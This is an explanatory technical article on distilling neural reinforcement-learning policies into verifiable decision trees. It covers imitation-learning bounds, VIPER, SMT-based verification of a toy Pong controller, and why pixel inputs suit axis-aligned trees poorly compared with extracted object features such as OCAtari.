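# Distilling pixel-based policies into decision trees: why perception gets in the way and what verification then covers

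## What is a distilled decision-tree controller, and why build one?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, such as a video game or a driving simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The controllers that perform best are usually deep neural networks, functions with thousands to millions of adjustable numbers. An engineer can tell little from those numbers about what the network will do in a situation it has not encountered before. A distilled decision-tree controller is a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests) that replaces such a network. Engineers train the network first, then train the tree to make the same choices.

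One reason to build a decision-tree controller is that a person can take in a sufficiently small tree at once and follow each of its parts, as *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out. The most important reason here is to prove properties of the controller's behaviour. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) chose trees because they can in principle represent very complex behaviour and still have a structure that existing verification software can handle. Much of the later work builds on their method, VIPER.

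### State, observation, policy and return

The state is the complete condition of the system at one moment. An observation is what the controller receives, which may omit part of the state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to reinforcement learning, warns that researchers often write "state" when the controller has only an observation. A policy, or controller, is the rule that maps what the controller receives to an action. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following that policy.

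In Pong, the Atari game in which a player slides a paddle to return a ball, the state of the game differs from what the player observes. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that the 128 bytes of the console's memory fully describe an Atari game's state, but a player sees only the screen. One screen shows where the ball and the paddles are, but not which way the ball is travelling, and the best paddle move depends on that direction. Controllers are therefore usually given the last four screens, and Hausknecht and Stone found no game among 49 widely studied Atari games in which four screens left the state undetermined. The ball's position and velocity are only four numbers, but the controller has to work them out from 28,224 pixel values, because each of the four screens is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

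A decision tree takes a list of numbers as input. Each inner node compares one of them with a threshold, for instance "is the ball's height at most 5?", and the result determines which branch to follow. Each leaf specifies an action. These trees are called axis-aligned because every test splits the input space at a right angle to one of its axes. Very small trees are sometimes enough. On cart-pole, the textbook task of keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues obtained the maximum return from a tree with one test and two leaves.

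Training the tree directly skips the network, but it worked badly in 2018. When Bastani and colleagues ran an earlier direct method on cart-pole for comparison, it reached a return of 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 training episodes. Their explanation came from research on compressing networks, which found that large networks do better mainly because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a simpler model can copy a solution that it could not have found by direct training. Direct training has since improved, and *SPOT* (2025) argues for optimising a tree's return without a teacher. Most of the experiments in the following sections still use distillation.

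### Why copying the oracle's own games is not enough

In distillation, the trained network serves as an oracle that supplies the action to imitate in any state. The obvious method is to run the oracle, record each state with the oracle's action, and fit a tree to the records as a classifier. But a controller's actions determine which states it faces next, so one wrong move by the tree may lead to a state the oracle never visited. The tree has no training examples from that state, so it is likely to err again.

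Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on this. Let an episode last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J stand for the total expected cost. If the student disagrees with the oracle on a fraction ε of the states that the oracle visits, then

J(student) ≤ J(oracle) + T²ε.

The bound grows with T² because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability about ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps after it. The bound is tight because in some problems the extra loss does grow this fast. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 1,000, the same loss as failing at every step. The bound therefore gives no guarantee, over episodes of this length, for a student that matches its oracle 99.9% of the time on the oracle's own states.

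The same work contains two examples from games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space, a student that learned only from a human driver's laps kept falling off. More laps did not help because they were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the student never learned what to do when it was right against one and often got stuck.

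Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The first round uses the oracle's own episodes. In each later round, the current student acts, and the oracle labels every state the student reached with the action the oracle would have taken there. DAgger adds these pairs to the earlier ones and fits a new student to all of them. At the end, it keeps the student that does best on validation. The kart controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

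The corresponding bound is

J(student) ≤ J(oracle) + uTε + O(1),

where ε is now the error of the best available student on the states that the students themselves visited. The factor u is the most that one departure from the oracle's action can cost if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. When the oracle can recover from a slip within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When a single slip is fatal, u can be as large as T and the square is back. The proof also needs a learning procedure with "no regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Strongly convex loss functions provide this.

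Later theory has narrowed the case for DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that training on the oracle's episodes alone can avoid the quadratic penalty if the learner uses the logarithmic loss, the oracle is deterministic, and the class of possible students contains the oracle. The last condition is reasonable when one network imitates another of the same design. But a small tree generally cannot reproduce a large network exactly, and Foster and colleagues note that the standard error bound for such students again worsens with the length of the episode. The original argument for DAgger therefore mostly holds for trees. In robotics, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors.

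### VIPER: spending a small tree where it counts

DAgger counts every disagreement with the oracle equally. That is wasteful if the student is a small tree that must disagree somewhere. In Pong, when the ball has just left the paddle and is flying away, almost any move will do. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, one move saves the point and the others lose it. The oracle's Q-function already contains this difference, and VIPER makes use of it. Each round has five steps:

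1. The current tree plays a number of episodes. In the first round the oracle plays.
2. The oracle labels every state in those episodes with its own action.
3. The labelled states join the pool from earlier rounds.
4. The algorithm draws a new training set from the pool, choosing each state with probability proportional to the weight V(s) − min Q(s,a), where the minimum runs over all actions a.
5. CART, a standard procedure that grows a tree one threshold test at a time, fits a new tree to this sample.

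After the last round VIPER returns the tree that performed best in cross-validation.

A state's weight is the oracle's expected return there minus the expected return after the worst possible action. If the oracle's expected return is 20 and the worst action would reduce it to 19.9, the weight is 0.1. In a state where the worst action would reduce it to 18, the weight is 2, and that state appears twenty times as often in the training set. Drawing states in proportion to their weights has the same effect, on average, as weighting the errors, so CART needs no changes. For oracles without a Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the oracle assigns to each action.

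The theory concerns an idealised version that Bastani and colleagues call Q-DAGGER. It runs DAgger with a convex loss, weighted as above, and after enough rounds it satisfies, with high probability,

J(student) ≤ J(oracle) + Tε + Õ(1),

where ε is the weighted training loss and the last term hides constants and logarithmic factors. The number of rounds has to grow roughly as T². The factor u has gone from the formula but not from the problem, since the weights inside ε play its part. What the new bound gains is that mistakes in harmless states now add almost nothing to it.

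Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The oracle walks left and, just before the end, turns down a side passage to a reward of T. A slightly smaller reward lies at the far right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle everywhere except at the turn, but it collects nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the oracle almost everywhere, yet it collects nearly T. Fidelity, the share of states in which the student picks the oracle's action, ranks the left-going policy higher, while the weighted loss correctly favors the right-going one.

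The guarantee does not cover decision trees. A tree's loss is not convex in its parameters, and Bastani and colleagues state that no online learning algorithm for trees has the properties that DAgger's proof requires. VIPER is therefore a heuristic modelled on an algorithm with a guarantee. It works well in practice, and on Atari Pong its trees were about a tenth the size of plain DAgger's. But the trees can still be large and perform slightly worse than the network. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the distilled tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Imitating the oracle can also waste a small tree's limited number of tests. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a grid world with holes in the ice where VIPER used part of its tree on a region that the oracle often crossed but the tree's own agent never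 reached. This left too few tests to keep the agent out of holes elsewhere.

So neither the oracle's good record nor the training procedure certifies the finished tree. Any assurance has to come from examining the tree afterwards.

### How a computer checks a tree

A decision tree with L leaves divides the state space into L boxes and assigns one fixed action to each. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) builds its verifier on this fact. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, intersects it with each box, and applies the system's dynamics to each piece using that box's action. The resulting sets together enclose every state the system can occupy one step later. The verifier repeats this for as many steps as desired, checking each time whether any set touches the forbidden region.

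The alternative is to encode the whole episode as a single formula, with a separate copy of the state variables for each time step and constraints that link each copy to the next. A solver then checks whether any assignment of values satisfies the constraints but violates the safety property. If the dynamics are linear within each region, the formula reduces to linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which SMT solvers such as Z3 can decide. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes both approaches. Propagating sets step by step is often more tractable, but small overestimates accumulate, so it may fail to certify a safe controller.

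Decision-tree controllers are only relatively easy to verify. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that verifying them is undecidable over unlimited time, even for the simplest dynamics, and PSPACE-complete over limited time, so the worst cases are almost certainly intractable. The paper also notes that trees are harder to verify than neural networks in one respect. A network usually gives similar actions in similar states, but a tree's action can change abruptly between neighbouring states, and each change splits the set of states that the verifier has to follow. Checking only at discrete time steps can also miss a violation that begins and ends between two steps.

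The number of steps a proof covers matters a good deal in practice. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the dynamics. König and colleagues later examined three VIPER trees and three directly trained ones on cart-pole, all with nearly perfect average returns. All six passed the ten-step check, but none could be certified for 200 steps, and one could be certified for only 27. A failed proof may reflect only the verifier's overestimates, but two of the VIPER trees did fail in real episodes. One of them failed from just 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so an ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would almost never find a failure.

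### A complete proof: toy Pong

One can get around the limit on time by finding an invariant, a condition that keeps re-establishing itself. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A ball bounces without friction off the top and sides of the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The state consists of the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (v_x, v_y), and the paddle's position x_p. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step, and the paddle extends 4 units to each side of its centre. The player loses if y = 0 while x is 4 or more units away from x_p.

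The oracle, a neural network, lasted the full 250 steps in each of 50 test games. VIPER distilled it into a 31-node tree, which also played perfectly. The task was then to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game goes on.

The invariant is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, which is long enough for the slowest ball to travel 20 units down and 20 back up. A ball that gets past the paddle never returns, and each return counts as a new start, so proving that every ball returns within 40 steps proves that the game never ends. Because only the paddle can turn a falling ball upward, a simpler check is enough: start with a falling ball and show that it is moving upward by the end of the 40 steps.

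Both the dynamics and their combination with the tree are linear within each of finitely many regions. For each time step and region, one constraint requires that if the previous state lies in the region, the next state follows from it by that region's linear rule. All these constraints must hold together, although the published formula joins them with "or", which would make it trivially true. The researchers then gave Z3 the negation of the claim, to search for a starting state in the upper half from which the ball does not come back. The tree is correct if no such state exists; otherwise, Z3 returns one as a counterexample.

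Z3 found a counterexample. If the ball starts near a side wall, the tree can move the paddle back and forth and miss the ball. The original network did not have this flaw, though the researchers could not tell whether it had others. They used the counterexample to work out two possible repairs. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, and the other was to lengthen the paddle by one unit, which changes the game rather than the controller. Z3 confirmed that either repair alone left no counterexamples. Each verification task took just under five seconds.

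In this proof, the laws of motion, the definition of losing and the tree's thresholds all use the same five state variables, so the controller and the dynamics fit together in one formula. Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction to state variables reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most verification needs a symbolic model of the dynamics anyway. They had no such model for the real Atari game and could not attempt a proof of correctness, although there too the tree received named quantities and not the screen. A tree that took the screen as input would test pixel brightness, and the solver would need further constraints to specify which image each state produces.

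## Why are raw pixels a hard input for a decision tree?

On the usual Atari input, each test in an axis-aligned tree reads one of the 28,224 pixel values. That value shows only whether something bright is at one spot in one frame, so locating the ball and the paddle takes a very long series of tests.

### Finding one bright pixel

A decision tree that tests one pixel at a time needs up to n − 1 tests to find the only bright pixel in an otherwise black image of n pixels. Each dark pixel it tests rules out only one position, so changing the order of the tests doesn't improve the worst case. An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 pixels, so the worst case is 7,055 tests. The average is about 3,500 if all positions are equally likely.

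If the tree instead receives the position as a single number from 1 to 7,056, the test "is the position at most 3,528?" rules out half the positions whatever the result, and each well-chosen test after it rules out about half of those remaining. Thirteen tests are enough, since 2¹³ is 8,192. If the row and column come as separate numbers, 14 tests are enough, seven for each. Identifying the position takes log₂ 7,056 ≈ 12.8 bits of information. A halving test provides one bit, while the first pixel test provides about 0.002 bits on average because its result is nearly always "dark".

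A tree that gives every position its own leaf has 7,056 leaves with either input, so in this example using coordinates reduces the tree's depth but not its size. But a controller seldom needs the exact position. If its action depends only on whether the ball is in the left half of the screen, a tree with coordinates needs one test on the column and two leaves. With pixels, the tree has to check all 3,528 positions in one half one at a time, which takes 3,529 leaves.

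Training such a tree is also difficult. At each node, CART chooses the test that best separates the actions in the training data. In the left-half problem, any pixel test splits off only one of the 7,056 positions and leaves the rest almost as mixed as before. All the candidate tests are about equally poor, so CART's choice among them depends on chance variation in the sample.

Real game objects are usually larger than one pixel, which reduces the number of tests needed. If the bright object is a block of 4 by 4 pixels, the tree can test one pixel in every four along each axis, 441 in total, and exactly one of them will be bright. Locating the block to within four pixels then takes at most 440 tests, compared with nine if each test could halve the remaining possibilities.

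### Adding a paddle

Suppose the ball is one bright pixel anywhere on a field of n by n pixels, and the paddle is one bright pixel on a separate row underneath. The rule is to move the paddle right if the ball's column, b, is greater than the paddle's column, p, and left otherwise.

A tree with pixel tests can work across the screen from the left edge, starting with the n field pixels in column 1. If one is bright, the ball cannot be to the right of the paddle, so the action is "left". If all are dark, the tree tests the paddle's pixel in column 1. If that is bright, the ball must be further right, so the action is "right". Otherwise the tree moves on to column 2. Each of the first n − 1 columns adds n + 1 leaves, and a last leaf covers the case in which both objects are in the final column. The total is (n − 1)(n + 1) + 1 = n² leaves.

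With b and p as inputs, the same sweep needs only two tests per column, starting with "is b at most 1?" and "is p at most 1?". This gives 2n − 1 leaves, the fewest possible for an axis-aligned tree on b and p. Each leaf covers a rectangle in the plot of b against p, but the boundary between the two actions runs along the diagonal. Two different points with b = p cannot share a leaf, because any rectangle that contains both also contains a point where the ball is to the right of the paddle. Similarly, no two points with b = p + 1 can share a leaf. There are n points of the first type and n − 1 of the second, and the two types need different actions, so each point needs its own leaf.

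An oblique tree, whose tests may combine several inputs, needs one test: is b − p greater than 0?

| Tests on | Leaves | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single pixels (left-to-right sweep) | n² | 4 | 9 | 7,056 |
| single coordinates | 2n − 1 | 3 | 5 | 167 |
| the difference b − p | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For n = 3, the pixel sweep has nine leaves: three "left" leaves for column 1, one "right" leaf, three more "left" leaves for column 2, another "right" leaf and the final "left" leaf. A different pixel tree might be smaller than the sweep, but for n = 84 none can have fewer than 3,529 leaves, because even with the paddle fixed in column 42, the tree has to separate the two halves of the field, as before.

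Most of the saving therefore comes from using coordinates, but a tree that can only test them one at a time still has to approximate a diagonal boundary with steps. The Atari programs printed in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoid this by testing differences between coordinates, such as the player's vertical position minus the ball's.

### Unfamiliar positions, altered images and moving balls

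A pixel tree learns what to do about a ball at a certain pixel only if the training data contain a ball there. If ball positions were random, about 37% of the 7,056 positions would still be missing after 7,056 frames, and covering all of them would take about 66,600 frames on average. Frames from real play would cover the field more slowly, since the ball tends to follow similar paths. A tree given the ball's coordinates can fill these gaps. If the oracle moves left when the ball is in column 40 and right when it is in column 44, CART puts a threshold between the two, which also determines the move for every column the ball has not yet visited.

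Small changes to the image can disable a pixel tree. Suppose the picture moves up by one row. The ball and the paddle keep their relative positions, so the correct move is the same. But the paddle is no longer on the row where the sweep tests for it, so every paddle test comes out dark and the tree can reach only "left" leaves. The paddle then goes left wherever the ball is. Inverting the colours has the same effect, because the first pixel is now bright. A tree on coordinates would be unaffected, as long as the coordinates can still be calculated correctly from the altered image.

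Velocity is also hard to read from pixels. To tell whether the ball is moving right, the tree must compare the ball's column in the newer of two frames with its column in the older one. This is the ball-and-paddle problem again, except that both positions can now be anywhere on a full field. The pixel sweep needs 2n(n − 1) + 1 leaves, or 13,945 for n = 84, just to determine whether the ball is moving right. If horizontal velocity is itself an input, one axis-aligned test is enough.

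An example from Pong suggests how much knowing the ball's velocity can help. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python controllers and revise them after each game. One version steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by 8 points. The next version aimed for the height the ball would reach five time steps later and won by 18. The revision also cut the tolerance around the target from 8 pixels to 4, so velocity may not explain the whole gain. Separate software supplied each object's position and velocity, so the program did not have to extract them from the screen.

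### What convolution adds

Neural networks that play from pixels usually begin with convolution. A convolutional layer places a small grid of weights, for instance 3 by 3, over each position in the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products. This produces a new image that is bright wherever the pattern in the weights occurs. The same nine weights serve all 7,056 positions, so training on a ball in one corner also improves detection everywhere else. If the ball moves three columns, the bright spot in the output moves three columns too. In a pixel tree, each node tests a single pixel, and what CART fits at one node does not carry over to the tests for other positions.

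Convolution outputs another image, however, not a coordinate, and later layers have to turn that image into an action through weighted sums over many positions. The network thus has both a shared detector and a way to combine many inputs at once, while an axis-aligned tree has neither. These abilities take a lot of computation. *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents* (Kelly and Heywood, 2017) puts the network in DQN, the deep-learning system that made Atari a standard benchmark, at more than 800,000 weights, all of which are used in every decision.

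### A weighted sum of pixels

The leaf counts above depend on the rule that each test uses a single pixel. Suppose instead that a test may use a weighted sum of all of them. Let a bright pixel count as 1 and a dark one as 0, and give each pixel its column number as its weight. For a lone bright pixel,

Σ (column × brightness) = the ball's column,

because every other term is zero. One threshold on this sum settles whether the ball is in the left half. The paddle rule also takes just one test. Each pixel in the field keeps its column number as its weight, each pixel in the paddle's row gets minus its column number, and the sum equals b − p. The tree shrinks from 7,056 leaves to two, although it still receives nothing but pixels. So the obstacle is the axis-aligned test and not the tree structure as such.

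Theory partly explains why an ordinary tree has trouble imitating such a sum. In *A Cautionary Tale on Fitting Decision Trees to Data from Additive Models*, Tan et al. (2022) studied functions that add up separate contributions from each input. They proved a lower bound on the error of trees that is much worse than the best rate any method can achieve. The bound arises because a tree averages the data separately within each leaf, which makes it less able to detect a pattern that runs across all the leaves, and not because CART chooses one test at a time. Their comparison concerns sums in which only a few inputs matter, whereas the column sum involves every pixel, so the result supports the point about images only indirectly.

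Some versions of CART do allow weighted sums. But the algorithm then has to fit thousands of weights at each node instead of choosing one pixel, which takes far more computation, and a person can no longer read the test. The sum also recovers the coordinate only under favourable conditions, and ordinary games break them in several ways:

- **Several objects.** The sum adds objects together. Balls in columns 10 and 70 give the same total as balls in columns 30 and 50. The paddle example worked because the ball and the paddle never shared a row.
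- **Backgrounds.** A uniform background that never changes does little harm, since the test can allow for it. A scrolling background changes the total in every frame, even if the ball stays still.
- **Changing appearance.** If the ball dims to half its brightness in column 60, it contributes 30 to the sum. A paddle in column 40 then moves left, away from the ball. If the ball vanishes for a frame, it contributes 0. This does happen on the Atari, where, as Kelly and Heywood note, objects often flicker from one frame to the next.

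Dimming alone is manageable when there is only one object. To test whether the object's column exceeds t, we can weight each pixel by its column minus t and check the sign of the sum, which brightness does not affect. But this does not work for comparing two objects that dim independently. In general, a detector has to isolate the ball by colour or shape before the sum is taken.

### Programs evolved directly on the screen

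Some programs without neural networks have nevertheless learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels. The best-known come from genetic programming, which makes random changes to programs and keeps those that score well. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) still cites two projects from 2017 and 2018 as its examples of this approach on Atari pixels.

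The later project, *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018), used Cartesian genetic programming, in which a program is a network of simple functions and the output of one can be the input of others. Each program received the red, green and blue layers of the screen as three matrices and had room for 40 function nodes, many of which typically play no part in the result. The project used no image-processing library. The functions included arithmetic on whole matrices, comparisons, statistics such as the mean and standard deviation, and list operations such as splitting, rotating and taking differences between neighbours. The program calculated a value for each possible action and chose the action with the highest value. Each evolutionary run tested 10,000 programs.

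These functions are much more powerful than a threshold on one pixel. For example, the mean of a matrix is a weighted sum of all its pixels. Results varied widely across the 61 games. The programs averaged 20 in Pong, where the maximum is 21, and 57,400 in Kung-Fu Master, where the best neural network in the comparison scored 40,835. In Breakout they reached only 13.2, compared with 31.8 for a human tester and between 369 and 767 for the deep reinforcement learning networks. In Seaquest they scored 724, compared with 39,097 for the best network.

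The high scores are weak evidence that the programs could detect what was happening on screen. The Kung-Fu Master program mostly repeated a crouching punch, chosen using little more than the average brightness of one colour layer. An early Centipede program used no pixels. It held the joystick down and to the left and fired continuously, which worked because few enemies reach that corner. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of evolved controllers on 61 games, in which controllers given pixels did best in five games and those given only random noise did best in seven. Their Boxing program is a better example of perception, since it followed its opponent and pinned it against the ropes.

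Kelly and Heywood took a different approach, which they named tangled program graphs. They first shrank the screen from 210 by 160 pixels to a grid of 42 by 32 tiles. Each tile became a number from 0 to 255 that encodes which of eight colours appear in it, so the input had 1,344 numbers. They used no image operators. Each evolved program used arithmetic on a few tiles to produce a bid, and the program with the highest bid in its team either set the joystick action or handed over to another team. In a later tutorial, *Emergent Policy Discovery for Visual Reinforcement Learning through Tangled Program Graphs*, Kelly, Smith and Heywood (2019) explain that the approach divides the task among modules that each use a very small part of the image. By then it had also been extended to VizDoom, a first-person shooting game.

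The 2017 experiments covered 20 games, which Kelly and Heywood chose because DQN had not reached human level in them. The evolved graphs had the best score of any learning algorithm in 14 games and beat a professional human tester in seven. The size of the solution varied with the game:

| Game | Evolved graph | DQN | Human | Instructions per decision | Share of grid used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
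| Battle Zone | 47,233 | 26,300 | 37,800 | 123 | 11% |
| Centipede | 34,732 | 8,309 | 11,963 | 516 | 39% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,156 | 2,311 | 15,693 | 1,036 | 83% |
| Seaquest | 1,368 | 5,286 | 20,182 | 392 | 37% |

Battle Zone can be played from a small part of the screen because its targets are large and the player only has to turn until one is in the centre. In Ms. Pac-Man the pills are spread across the maze, and the graph needed most of the grid and 111 teams. The choice of games favours the method in the comparison with DQN. Each decision also used only one frame, so the programs could not directly detect motion or flickering objects. Still, the experiments show that a program can play some games well from a few hundred coarse image values. These programs are not small trees, though, and neither project tried to prove anything about them.

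The strongest later results come from programs written by a language model. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write and repeatedly improve Python controllers without neural networks. The Breakout controller first read the console's memory and reached the maximum score of 864. Codex then replaced the memory-reading code with code that finds the paddle, ball and bricks by their colours. This image-only version scored 310, then 428 and finally 864, after 14,504 further game steps. Codex used those steps to develop the new detectors and do some retuning, since the rules for returning the ball already existed.

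Weng also ran the agent on 57 Atari games without human help, three times with the screen as input and three times with the memory. The median score (0 is random play, 1 is human level) was 0.81 with the screen after about 9.7 million steps, and 0.59 with the memory. Two standard implementations of PPO, a common method for training neural networks, reached 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million. So Atari pixels were no handicap for code that can pick out objects by colour. However, unlike the evolved programs' games, Weng's did not repeat actions at random, which makes it easier to score with a memorised sequence. In Montezuma's Revenge, one run scored 400 points with a fixed route of 86 action sequences that hardly depended on the screen.

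Objects on the Atari are also unusually easy to detect, because they have flat colours and a few fixed shapes. Weng expects code alone to fall short where perception is more complex, and cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, in pure Python without a neural network.

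## What did the successful Atari trees actually read?

The best-known decision trees for Atari games read named quantities, such as the height of the ball, instead of the screen. Other software had already located the objects. Bastani and colleagues established this approach in 2018 with the tree that VIPER produced for Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) covered nine games with agents called SCoBots. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduced INTERPRETER, a method that turns a trained network into a short Python program. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared trees with other simple controllers. The three later projects all took their inputs from OCAtari,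 a software package that lists the objects in an Atari game.

| Work | Oracle's input | Tree's input | Size and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (VIPER) | screen images | position and motion of the ball and the player's paddle | 769 nodes, 21 out of 21 in Pong |
| Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (SCoBots) | properties of objects and relations between them | the same | similar to or better than image-reading networks in nine games |
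| *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (INTERPRETER) | probably object positions | object positions and the differences between them | 64 nodes, matched the oracle in six of eight games |
| Kohler and colleagues | screen images | object positions | at most 128 nodes, solved Pong but not Seaquest |

### An oracle with images and a tree without them

VIPER's oracle for Pong was a DQN that received screen images and scored the maximum of 21 in each of 50 test games. The tree received the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity. It also received the vertical position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the player's paddle. Bastani and colleagues call this input seven-dimensional, but they list eight values. They extracted the values from the raw images but do not explain how.

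The oracle and the tree can have different inputs because distillation needs only the oracle's outputs. At each step of a game, the oracle receives the latest screens and returns a value for each action, while separate software converts the same moment of play into the eight numbers. VIPER stores those numbers with the oracle's highest-valued action, and CART fits a tree to the stored pairs. The tree doesn't learn to find the ball from the screen, so the extraction software has to run before every decision the tree makes.

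This only works if the features contain whatever the right action depends on. Suppose two screens yield the same eight numbers, but the oracle moves up on one and down on the other, perhaps because the opponent's paddle is in a different place. The tree must choose the same action for both, so it will disagree with the oracle at least once, however large it is. In Pong, the tree matched the oracle's perfect score, so anything else the network took from the screen was unnecessary for winning.

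VIPER trained the tree in 80 rounds of ten games each. The tree needed 31 nodes to reach a return of 0, where the two players score equally often, 127 nodes to reach 20, and 769 to reach 21. With plain DAgger, the same returns took 127, 3,459 and 7,967 nodes.

Later experiments with INTERPRETER did not reproduce this advantage. On the standard Atari version of Pong, trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without VIPER's extra weight on mistakes that lose more reward. The paper offers several possible reasons: the oracle's values may have been poor estimates, the trees used oblique tests, and the experimenters limited the number of leaves rather than the depth. The tenfold saving may therefore be specific to VIPER's setup.

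In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) reused VIPER's pretrained Pong network as the oracle. Their controller is a set of decision trees plus a rule that compares weighted sums of the inputs to choose which tree to use. It scored 21, as did ordinary VIPER trees, but it agreed with the oracle more often. The ordinary trees stopped improving at a depth of about 30. *MoËT* lists the state variables for cart-pole and three other control tasks, but for Pong it gives only the range of scores. Since Vasic and colleagues reused VIPER's training procedure as well as its oracle, their trees probably read VIPER's features too. They proved properties of their controllers only for cart-pole.

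### What the robustness figures measure

Since Bastani and colleagues lacked a model of Atari Pong's dynamics, they checked robustness, which does not require one. A tree is robust at a state with radius ε if its action stays the same whenever every feature changes by at most ε. Robustness concerns a single decision, so verifying it does not show that the tree wins the game.

The radius is the distance from the current state to the nearest leaf with a different action. It is easy to calculate for a tree because each leaf covers a box. Suppose the ball is at height 50 and the paddle's velocity is 1.5, and a leaf with a different action covers heights up to 48 and velocities of at least 2. Reaching that leaf takes a change of 2 in height and 0.5 in velocity, and its distance is the larger of these, 2. At five randomly chosen states, the radii ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took less than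 2.9 seconds to compute. The larger DAgger tree took 36 to 40 seconds.

For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, at the same five states. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. They ran it on a network trained for this comparison on the same seven-dimensional input of extracted features as the tree, not on the image-reading oracle. The experiment therefore leaves open how hard the oracle would be to verify.

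The radii are in the units of the features and cannot be converted into an allowable change to the image, because how pixel changes affect the features depends on the extraction software. Darkening every background pixel slightly might leave all eight numbers unchanged, while recolouring a few pixels might make the software identify part of the score as the ball, which would shift the ball's reported position by far more than 2.8.

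Even a small detection error can exceed the radii. This example assumes that positions are in pixels and that the software calculates motion by subtracting positions in successive frames, which the paper does not specify. If the software places the paddle one pixel too high in a single frame, one frame later the velocity is off by 1, the acceleration by 2 and the jerk by 3. This change in the tree's input is larger than the largest of the five radii. The tree might still choose the same action, but the robustness result would no longer guarantee it.

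Bastani and colleagues argue that symbolic features are reasonable for safety-critical systems and necessary for most verification. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first depends on the system. Many machines measure their own joint angles or wheel speeds, so the tree's input comes directly from sensors. In Pong the numbers were extracted from images, so the argument justifies starting the analysis after the extraction step but gives no evidence that the step works.

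### OCAtari: objects from the console's memory

Extracting features separately for each game takes work, and *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) does it for more than 40 games. The package runs on top of the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard research software for Atari games. At every step it returns a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and colour. Some objects also have an orientation or a value, such as the level of an oxygen bar. OCAtari can produce this list in two ways.

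The vision-based method searches the screen for known colours in known places. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the score are the same orange, but the paddle always stays between the white lines at the top and bottom of the field. The code therefore looks for an orange object in the strip where the paddle moves. These rules are written by hand for one game, much like the colour rules in Weng's Breakout program. They find only visible objects, so an object that blinks off or passes behind another drops out of the list.

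The memory-based method decodes the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen image. To learn what each byte means, the researchers had people and programs play while the vision-based method tracked the objects, then looked for bytes whose values rose and fell with an object's position. They also changed individual bytes and watched what moved on the screen. Some games required further decoding. Kangaroo stores the player's height partly as a category, and in River Raid the code has to reconstruct positions from a grid and offsets. The memory-based method is about 50 times faster than the vision-based one, which makes it attractive for training runs with millions of frames.

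To measure accuracy, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues compared the two lists over 500 frames of play per agent and game. They counted an object as correct if the two methods placed its centre within five pixels of each other. The F1-score combines the share of memory-based detections that the vision-based method confirmed with the share of vision-based detections that the memory-based method also found. It averaged 94% across seven games, ranging from 87% in Ms. Pac-Man to 99% in Tennis, with Pong at 94%. Against the same reference, SPOC and SPACE, two neural networks that learn to discover objects without labels, averaged 77% and 31% respectively.

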